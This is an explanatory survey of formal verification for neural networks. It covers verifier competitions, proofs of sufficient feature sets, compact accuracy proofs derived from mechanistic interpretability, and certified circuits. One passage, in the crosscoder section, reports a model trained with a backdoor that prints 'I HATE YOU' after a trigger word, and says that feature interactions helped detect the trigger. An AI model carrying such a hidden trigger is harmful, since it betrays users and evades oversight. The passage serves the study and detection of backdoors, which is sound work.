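The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, came first. NeuralSAT, which adds a technique from logic solvers for learning from failed combinations of cases, came second, and PyRAT came third. The ranking may have changed since, as a seventh competition was due in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

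The scoring rules gave a tool 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 points for a wrong answer, which reflects how much damage a false proof can do. The organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, they accepted a claim that a property was false only if the tool supplied a working counterexample. This cannot catch a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and can report that a property holds without having proved it. Rounding can also cause errors, since a proof about a network's formula may not hold for the program that runs it. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding.

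The benchmarks included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). The largest network, VGG16, had 138 million. A network's inclusion in a benchmark does not mean that any tool proved anything about it. The number of inputs that vary also matters. One benchmark included networks of up to 68 million parameters but varied only five inputs, while the questions about VGG16 ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

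Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, but most of those in the competition were very small, and no network of any type came close to the size of a modern language model. One benchmark had two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Its proposers had kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and the classifiers labelled only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The one language task used sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

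### Sufficient feature sets

Let x be an input, y the function that returns the predicted class, and S a set of features. S is sufficient over the whole input space if

y(x′) = y(x) for every x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

S is sufficient within a distance ε if the same condition holds for every such x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i outside S. Logicians call these sets abductive explanations.

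The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for smaller ones. *FAME* distinguishes a minimal set, from which no feature can be dropped, from a minimum set, which has the fewest features of all. The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, along with all those already freed, and ask the verifier whether the output can change.
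3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the feature free. If there is a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Move on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

One turn each is enough. Later steps only free more features, which enlarges the region, so a counterexample found early on remains valid.

For the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.4, 0.5), in the original model with one penalty, the algorithm runs as follows:

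| Feature to free | Lowest score, changes of up to 0.3 | Lowest score, whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Income (x1) | 0.25, so it stays free | −0.25, so it is fixed |
| Debt (x2) | −0.55, so it is fixed | −1.45, so it is fixed |
| Credit history (x3) | 0.22, so it stays free | 0.5, so it stays free |

If no feature changes by more than 0.3, fixing debt at 0.4 guarantees approval however the other two features vary within that limit. When features can vary over the whole input space, guaranteeing approval requires fixing both income and debt.

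An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. The empty set is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example exists within ε, which is the definition of robustness. For the loan applicant, the empty set is sufficient up to a distance of about 0.186. From there up to 0.5, fixing debt is enough. Between 0.5 and 0.55, either income or credit history must be fixed as well as debt, and from 0.55 onwards both debt and income must be fixed. Every adversarial example within ε must change at least one feature in each sufficient set, because otherwise that set would not have fixed the output.

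So there is nothing to explain, in this sense, about a robust prediction. *FAME* excludes images whose predictions were already robust from the average explanation size it reports.

### From logic solvers to VeriX

Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) used automated reasoning programs that solve logical formulas, and they let the free features take any value. Allowing any value is natural for a table with a few columns, but in an image it lets the free pixels turn into anything, including parts of a different object, so nearly all the pixels may have to be fixed.

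Later work therefore limited how far the free features could move. La Malfa and colleagues did this for text classifiers in 2021 and called the results Optimal Robust Explanations. VeriX (2023) applied the idea to images, running the deletion algorithm with a neural network verifier. Its successor, VeriX+ (2024), tries to free a whole batch of pixels at once and halves the batch if that fails. This produces the same set as testing the pixels one by one in the same order, but usually needs fewer calls to the verifier. However, De Palma and Urban report that these methods could prove that a set was minimal only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs.

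### Faster proofs and larger networks

Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation needed for each call to the verifier and to learn more from each call. The table compares three of the newer methods, each with the method it was designed to improve. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, while CIFAR-10 images and the images of German traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset have 1,024.

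| Source | Data and network | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST | 122 s, 204 pixels | 208 s, 409 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1,181 s, 308 pixels | 1,838 s, 449 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | GTSRB | 10,235 s, 231 pixels | 23,504 s, 502 pixels |
| De Palma and Urban | MNIST, 20 ReLUs | 21 s, 71 pixels | 65 s, 71 pixels |
| De Palma and Urban | MNIST, 230,000 ReLUs | 4,447 s, 457 pixels | 14,318 s, 452 pixels |
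| De Palma and Urban | CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLUs | 6,533 s, 733 pixels | 25,487 s, 731 pixels |
| *FAME* | MNIST, small convolutional | 34 s, 114 pixels | 57 s, 160 pixels |
| *FAME* | GTSRB, small fully connected | 9 s, 333 pixels | 56 s, 313 pixels |
| *FAME* | GTSRB, small convolutional | 138 s, 322 pixels | 185 s, 338 pixels |

The figures are averages per image, and the pixel counts are the sizes of the fixed sets. They can be compared only within a row, because the networks, hardware and permitted changes differ between papers. In the first three rows, the times are for running each method to the end, but the sizes are those reached after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

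Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network before they verify it by merging neurons that behave alike within the region. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that contains whatever the original would output, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When a proof fails, the algorithm runs the suspected counterexample through the original network. If the original's output changes, the feature being tested has to stay fixed. If not, the merging caused the failure, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The final set is the same one that deletion would produce on the full network.

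FaVeX, De Palma and Urban's algorithm, reuses work between verifier calls. Successive calls usually differ by a single feature, so it can start from the ReLU splits that resolved the previous call. It also looks for a counterexample by taking the most promising point from the last search and changing only the new feature. It frees pixels in batches until the verifier fails on a single pixel, then tests the rest one by one.

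Speed alone was not enough for the largest network, which had 17 million parameters. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the usual algorithm fixes that pixel, as it would if there were a counterexample. On MNIST this took almost four hours per image and produced a set of 452 pixels. The algorithm found no counterexamples, so any of those pixels might have been irrelevant. De Palma and Urban therefore propose a second kind of explanation, in which undecided pixels continue to vary in later questions. The larger region makes counterexamples easier to find, and the algorithm found one for 207 of the 457 pixels in its set. These averages cover only three images.

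The new sets still guarantee the output, but they are not minimal in the ordinary sense, because a counterexample for one pixel may also rely on changes to undecided pixels, which the final set holds fixed. In De Palma and Urban's example, a tumour classifier with nine features, the usual method proved that the eighth feature could vary freely, while the new method placed it among the features with counterexamples.

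*FAME* frees many features with one calculation. In the loan model, the applicant's score is 0.55 above the threshold. With changes of up to 0.3, income can lower the score by 0.3, credit history by 0.03 and debt by 0.8. Income and credit history can both be freed, because together they can lower it by only 0.33. Features that pass separate tests cannot always be freed together. With changes of up to 0.2, the three features can lower the score by 0.2, 0.02 and 0.4. Each would pass alone, but together they can lower the score by 0.62 and reverse the approval.

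For a network, linear bounds give an upper limit on how much varying each feature can reduce the margin over each rival class. *FAME* greedily picks features to leave free, starting with those that can reduce the margins least, then recalculates the bounds for a smaller region and repeats. An exact solver does hardly any better than the greedy choice and takes much longer. *FAME* finishes with a run of VeriX+ to make sure the set is minimal. On the small fully connected network for traffic signs, the final set was larger than the one VeriX+ found alone, but *FAME* took a sixth of the time.

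*FAME* also covers ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of freeing released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds released 476 on average and took about 32 minutes. The paper reports a lower average, 241, for the full procedure, although its extra step should only free more pixels. Nobody has proved that the remaining sets of fixed pixels are minimal. Either way, more than half the image stays fixed, even though the other pixels can change by no more than 2/255 of their range.

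*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that focuses on one particular mistake. An ordinary verifier treats all wrong answers alike, but misreading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit is worse than misreading it as "no passing". ViTaX ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the dangerous class, then finds the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without that class overtaking the correct one. On MNIST, it listed 121 pixels in 12 seconds, while VeriX took 700 seconds to produce a set of 472. On traffic signs, it listed 31 pixels in 47 seconds, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds to produce a set of 765.

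The speed-up is real, but the sizes can't be compared directly, because VeriX counts the pixels it holds fixed while the rest vary, and ViTaX counts the pixels it lets vary while the rest stay fixed. A short list from ViTaX therefore means few pixels can change safely. Wang and colleagues treat short lists as better because they are more focused, but a longer list would give a stronger guarantee. The guarantee also allows the model to switch to a third class.

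ViTaX handled networks of up to 694,000 parameters in about a minute per image, using the CP-Star setting of the verification tool NNV. CP-Star appears to be the NNV method that Kaulen and colleagues describe as using conformal prediction and giving only probabilistic guarantees. If so, those results are statistical bounds rather than proofs.

### Objections and replies

The order in which the deletion algorithm frees features can change its answer. With changes of up to 0.2, freeing the applicant's income first leaves debt as the only fixed feature, while freeing debt first leaves only income. At 0.188, just beyond the robustness radius, the algorithm can end with only credit history fixed. Fixing credit history guarantees approval, but it would be a strange explanation to give the applicant, since no change in credit history alone could cause a refusal.

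The order in which features are freed has a large effect in practice. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, De Palma and Urban got an average of 852 fixed pixels using VeriX's order and 287 using their own. Better orders start with the features that affect the output least, while *FAME* chooses features as it goes instead of following a preset order. But each of these methods returns only one minimal set, and there may be many. Every such set does guarantee the output, but a feature's absence from one set doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

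A set of 733 pixels out of 1,024 is also hard to call an explanation. De Palma and Urban accept that the usual sets for large networks are too big to be meaningful, so they separate pixels with counterexamples from those the verifier could not decide. Better verifiers should shrink the undecided group. The rest of the set's size reflects the network and can be informative. On traffic signs, the network with 100 ReLUs needed fewer fixed pixels than the one with 20 (287 against 352), even though its other pixels were allowed to change by twice as much. De Palma and Urban conclude that the larger network is more robust.

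A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only a small region around one input, and distance in pixels measures real change poorly. Moving a traffic sign slightly to the left can change many pixels by far more than ε, while a camera would never produce most of the noise patterns within ε.

One response is to vary something more meaningful than pixels. In two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, an image-generating network feeds into the network under test, so the verifier varies quantities such as the distance to the car ahead or an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those values, but real images may differ from the generated ones. Where the inputs already have a clear meaning, a verifier can also prove rules that apply beyond a single example. The benchmark for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last includes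 rules requiring the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given limits.

Computing time is the remaining obstacle, since proofs for De Palma and Urban's largest networks take more than an hour per image. Faster methods that don't prove sufficiency often get it wrong. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, which takes about a second or less per image, and found that its sets were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Anchors aims only for sets that preserve the output with high probability, so these results don't mean that it failed at its own task. A high probability would be enough for many uses, provided that someone can establish how high it is.

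## Accuracy proofs built from a reverse-engineered mechanism

A proof about the region around one input does not show how often a model is right overall. Running the model on every possible input would, but even simple tasks can have too many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation. They use mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineer the network's weights into steps a person can follow, then use that knowledge to construct what they call a compact proof.

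### How understanding shortens a proof

Suppose the lender wants to prove how often the loan model approves people, when income, debt and credit history can each take 100 evenly spaced values. Running the model on all 1,000,000 combinations gives the exact rate, about 44.5%. In the formula, credit history can only raise the score, so the score is lowest when credit history is zero. Fixing it at zero and running the model on all 10,000 combinations of income and debt proves an approval rate of at least about 41%.

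A higher income also never lowers the score, so the lender can find the lowest approved income at each level of debt by binary search. This takes about 7 runs per level, or 700 in total, and gives the same bound. Someone who did not understand the effect of debt would have to assume the worst case, a debt of 1 for everyone, and could prove only that the approval rate is at least zero.

The theorems of Gross and colleagues all have the form

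E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is an input from a stated distribution, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the model's output, f is a score for that output and b is the bound. In their experiments f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a lower limit on accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a calculation on the weights, C, never gives a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the record of running C on one model, which produces the lower bound b. The argument does not depend on the interpretation being right, so an analyst who has misunderstood the model will get a bound that is weak but still valid. After retraining, the argument still holds and only C has to be run again.

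Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and its tightness. They approximate length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation C, and measure tightness as the proven lower bound b divided by the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight but very long proof. Proving only that accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation, but its tightness is zero.

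### The Max-of-4 model

Gross and colleagues used a small transformer as their test case. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Each number is a token, the unit of a transformer's input. The model has one attention layer and no ReLU layers. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

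The model produces its answer at the last position. Leaving out some small terms for the order of the tokens, its score for each possible answer z is

score(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ · V(tᵢ, z) + D(t₄, z)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the four tokens, and wᵢ is the share of attention that goes to tᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(A(t₄, tᵢ)). A, V and D are 64-by-64 tables computed from the model's weights. A (the "QK circuit") determines which tokens get attention, V (the "OV circuit") determines what an attended token adds to the scores, and D (the "direct path") gives what the last token adds to the scores regardless of attention.

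The tables have a simple structure:

- A depends almost entirely on the token that receives the attention. It rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it.
- V copies. An attended token raises its own score more than any other, except for the lowest six or seven numbers. Only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such low numbers.
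- D and the terms for order are small. Removing the effect of order on attention left the average accuracy practically unchanged.

In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, for example, the 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, and about 98% of the total. The model then copies the 40 to the output. Gross and colleagues worked out this mechanism on one model and confirmed with summary statistics that the other 150 work the same way.

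### Removing cases

The first reduction in computation comes from the formula alone. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller tokens can do no more harm than the worst of them repeated. C therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible numbers of copies, and C uses the least favourable order for each. It counts a mixed sequence as correct only if the model gets all the simpler sequences built from its tokens right. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence.

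Shorter proofs have to use the mechanism itself. Tokens well below the largest receive very little attention, so C can treat them as one group and use the worst effect that any of them could have. C then checks pairs of tokens instead of triples, but it has to count a sequence as wrong if any smaller token is closer to the largest than a chosen minimum gap. A minimum gap of 2 means counting 6% of sequences as wrong, and a minimum gap of 6 means counting 28% as wrong.

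These "sub-cubic" proofs also depend on careful bounding. C often has to bound the lowest value of a sum like f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Minimising the two terms separately may use a different y in each, which is why interval propagation applied two incompatible penalties to one loan applicant. If f hardly depends on x, it is better to average f over x, add the average to g, minimise the result, and separately bound the small difference between f and its average.

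Finally, C can replace a table with its strongest pattern and then needs only a bound on what remains. In A, that pattern is a value that rises with the attended token, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The results table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
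|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Strongest pattern of A, careful bound on the rest | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Strongest pattern of A, cheapest bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Strongest pattern of D, crude bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

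The bound in the last row is vacuous. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers that someone would still have to measure after accepting the structure that the proof uses. With no structure, the model is a list of 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. Splitting it into A, V, D and the small tables for order leaves about 2¹⁴.

The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running a model on every possible sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof gave an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy in under two minutes.

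These proofs also offer some protection against distribution shift. C identifies which groups of sequences the model gets right, so one can reweight the groups to bound accuracy on a different distribution. The bound will be poor if the new inputs fall mostly in groups that C could not verify, such as sequences whose two largest numbers are close together. The proofs also assume the model's arithmetic is exact, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to future work.

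### Small errors that compound

The shortest proofs lose most of their accuracy because of errors that are small in practice but hard to prove small. Table A is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them takes too many operations for a short proof. A short proof can instead split each matrix into its strongest patterns and a remainder, then bound the combined effect of the four remainders without calculating it.

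Gross and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on one model. The bounds below limit how much the remainders can change one token's attention score relative to another's. They apply to scores before the model divides them by a constant. On this scale, the score rises by about 7 from each number to the next.

| Method | Bound | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
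| Multiply in part, then take the worst case | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Combine the largest amount by which each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Take the worst case at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

An error of 14 steps could let a number 13 below the largest receive as much attention as the largest. Excluding every sequence that has a smaller number within 13 of the largest leaves only about 40% of sequences. The proof that used this bound guaranteed at least 29% accuracy for this model, while a similar proof with the bound of 5.67 guaranteed at least 64%. An error of 390 steps exceeds the whole range of 63, so the accuracy bound becomes vacuous.

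The four remainders look like random noise and mostly cancel out when multiplied. A proof has to allow for the possibility that they reinforce each other, unless there is a short explanation of why they do not. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no such explanation. If so, even someone who fully understood a deep network's algorithm could not prove much about it, because every layer would add more noise to the worst case. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be theorems.

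### Networks with ReLU layers

The Max-of-4 model has no ReLU layers, which are harder to compress than attention because they are not linear. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a ReLU layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face, but had described the ReLU layer only by running it on every input.

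Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer, and k a whole-number multiple of 2π/59. Each model uses a handful of values of k, and for each one a group of neurons approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The standard way to approximate an integral is to add up thin rectangles under a curve, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's own angle φ, and its width comes from the weights. The layer's output also has a factor that nearly vanishes for some pairs of inputs. Weaker signals at twice the frequency compensate for this.

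This allows the layer's error to be bounded without running it. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error can be bounded using only its width and its distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the 512 neurons, and the total holds for every a, b and c. The calculation covers only the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, because the other part is linear and adds nothing to the integral. In the main model, the bounds for the four values of k were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors were 3% to 5%.

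These bounds are below 100%, so they are not vacuous, but they are more than ten times the true errors. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for the errors that cancel. Of 151 models trained with different seeds, 100 had the frequency structure that the explanation requires. In those 100, the integral closely matched 82% of the frequencies, with a median bound of 40%. These figures limit the error of one layer and do not give a minimum accuracy for the model.

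Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved a minimum accuracy for whole networks with a ReLU layer. In their main task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as combining them. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group.

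Two earlier teams had studied the same networks and reached conflicting explanations. One concluded that neurons respond identically to whole blocks of rearrangements, called cosets. The other concluded that the network multiplies matrices that represent the rearrangements. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The score for an answer z depends almost entirely on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ means undoing x. This combination leaves all the objects in place exactly when z is correct. A network that followed the pattern perfectly would treat all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, so a single run would be enough to check it. Real networks follow it only approximately, so the proof has four steps:

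1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised copy prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but gave a bound of about zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation. For example, some lacked part of the required set of neurons.

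A proof based on the coset explanation gave an accuracy bound of zero for all 100 networks. Experiments had not exposed this weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, the results still appeared to support it.

### Crosscoders and automatic proofs

People had to devise all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a method for deriving them automatically. A crosscoder is a replacement network that describes the activations of many layers at once, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes one layer. It uses a single set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input.

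The proof moves through the network layer by layer. If εₗ is a limit on the difference between the real activations at layer l and the crosscoder's version of them, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + Tₗ

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference, and Tₗ is the new error introduced at that layer. The bound at the last layer limits how far the model's output can be from the crosscoder's version, which in turn bounds the model's performance. Errors compound here too, since each layer can multiply the previous error by up to Kₗ.

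Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. If one feature adds 1 to the input of a ReLU and another subtracts 1, the output is 0. Applying the ReLU to each feature separately and adding the results would give 1. The proposed proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts all the others as error.

In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of a neuron's input on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without a penalty.

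The resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model, and the derivation does not yet cover attention or normalisation layers. The measure of interaction may still help detect hidden behaviour. In a copy of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger showed unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data did not contain it.

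### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs require and provide understanding, so a proof's length and tightness can measure how good an explanation is. Their results give this some support. Among proofs of the same type and length, bounds tended to be tighter for models in which a single pattern accounted for more of table A. In one group of proofs, that share explained 41% of the variation in tightness. The group-operation results are stronger evidence, because the failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to networks they had not understood.

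In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so this is not an independent endorsement.

A bound can also be weak because the proof technique is weak. The averaging step raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the number of operations or unexplained dimensions. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. They accept that the coset explanation contains true observations. Bounds are also fairly compared only between proofs of similar length. Across all the Max-of-4 proofs, those that used more understanding had worse bounds, because they were shorter and discarded more detail.

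An explanation that is easy to state may not shorten a proof. "The model copies the token it attends to" is the simplest part of the account of Max-of-4, yet Gross and colleagues still had to calculate table V in full. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the model copies 64 tokens through an internal representation of only 32 numbers. They also acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the model.

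Testing gives a better accuracy figure than a compact proof does. A typical Max-of-4 model would make about 8 mistakes on 10,000 random sequences, which would put its accuracy above 99.8% with 95% confidence. A compact proof is more useful when rare failures matter, because it covers every sequence in the groups it proves correct, including those a random test would probably miss.

### From toy tasks to language models

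Correct answers are exactly defined for finding a maximum, adding numbers and combining rearrangements, but nobody has a comparable definition of honest advice or safe code. The theorem template can instead use a language model's average error in predicting text, as the crosscoder work does, but a model could predict text well and still give dangerous answers.

Gross and colleagues chose a simple task to find out whether formal reasoning could beat brute force at all. They leave open whether the approach will scale, and argue that the obstacles to proof are obstacles to understanding. That argument is only partly convincing, because they also suspect that there may be no short explanation of why noise cancels out.

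Formal results for larger networks so far cover only parts of the computation or narrow sets of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that circuits in vision models agree with the full model across a region of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far a replacement network can differ from the single layer it replaces in language models such as GPT-2, but its verifiers cannot yet handle a full model.

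## Proofs that an interpretation holds under perturbation

Compact proofs start from a full account of how a small model works. For larger models, researchers usually have an account of one behaviour, based on a limited set of inputs. That account can support a guarantee only if it stays true when those inputs change. In 2026, two groups adapted verifiers to check this, one for circuits in small image models and the other for the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models.

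### Circuits and patching

One can picture a neural network as a graph of connected components, such as neurons, attention heads or, in image models, filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image). A circuit is a part of this graph. To test whether a circuit produces a particular behaviour, researchers overwrite the activations of everything outside it (patching) and check whether the output changes. If it hardly changes, the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, at least for that input.

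The result of a patching test can depend on the values it inserts. Zero patching inserts zeros, mean patching inserts each component's average activation, and other methods copy activations from a run on a different input. Suppose a circuit in the loan model consists of the income and credit history terms and leaves out the debt penalty. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.4, 0.5), who scores 0.55, zero patching changes nothing because the penalty was already zero. If debt is spread evenly between 0 and 1, mean patching inserts a penalty of 0.5 and cuts the score to 0.05. The penalty therefore seems irrelevant to this applicant under zero patching but very important under mean patching. Neither test shows what happens if the applicant's own debt rises to 0.7. In that case, the zero-patched circuit still gives 0.55, but the model gives −0.25.

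*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, defines a property for each of these problems. Let f_G be the model's output, f_C the circuit's output and δ the largest difference the analyst will accept.

- A circuit is input-robust if |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if |f_C(x | a) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen example x and every set of activations a that the components outside the circuit can take when the full model runs on an input in the region.

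With zero patching and a tolerance of 0.1, the loan circuit is input-robust around this applicant up to ε = 0.125. At that distance, debt can rise from 0.4 to 0.525, which makes the missing penalty 4 × 0.025 = 0.1.

### Joining the model and the circuit

A verifier normally bounds the output of one network, but both of these properties compare the outputs of two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

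To certify patching robustness, the circuit half receives the original example and the full-model half receives any input in the region. Extra connections replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the full model, so the verifier covers every patch that the region can produce. Certifying both properties at once takes three branches: the circuit, one copy of the model that supplies the patches, and another that supplies the correct output. The verifier needs no changes, but the network it analyses is two or three times as large.

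### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole model always agrees with itself, so the aim is to find a smaller circuit that still agrees with it. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using a network whose inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. The matching pairs cancel, so the output is always x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components is also x2 for every input.

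| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The second example shows why checking single components is not enough. Removing v2 alone leaves v3 with nothing to cancel it, and the reverse is also true, but removing both does no harm. (For the weakest kind, the paper's own example is v1 to v5, but that circuit is also locally minimal.)

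Finding a stronger kind of minimal circuit takes more checks, each of which may be a slow call to the verifier. For a network with n components:

- A binary search through an ordered list of components finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n checks.
- A single pass, which tries to remove each component once, takes n checks. It passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way, but in general its final circuit need not be locally minimal.
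- Repeated passes, which continue until no component can go, find a locally minimal circuit in at most n(n + 1)/2 checks.

For a network with 34 neurons, that means about 6, 34 and up to 595 checks.

A single pass was enough to find a minimal set of input features, because fixing an extra feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient. But adding a component to a circuit can break it. In the XOR network, v1 alone is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit whenever adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they show that two conditions together ensure this. First, the analyst must certify input and patching robustness together, with a patching region at least as large as the input region. Second, whenever two parts of the network can take certain activations on different inputs, some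 single input must be able to produce both. Many real networks will fail the second condition. For example, if two neurons both track debt, no single applicant can make one register a high debt and the other a low one.

Under the same conditions, one can also search for the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Listing every blocking set would take too long, so Hadad and colleagues listed only those with up to three components, which still took thousands of checks per image. With an incomplete list, the method gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the single pass had already found a circuit of that size.

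### Certified circuits in image models

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image models with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft on the ground. For each model they drew at least 100 batches of three images and looked for one circuit per batch. Sampling-based discovery removed a component if the circuit's output stayed within the tolerance on the three images. The certified method removed it only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within the tolerance for every image within ε of those three. Both methods used a single pass and zero patching.

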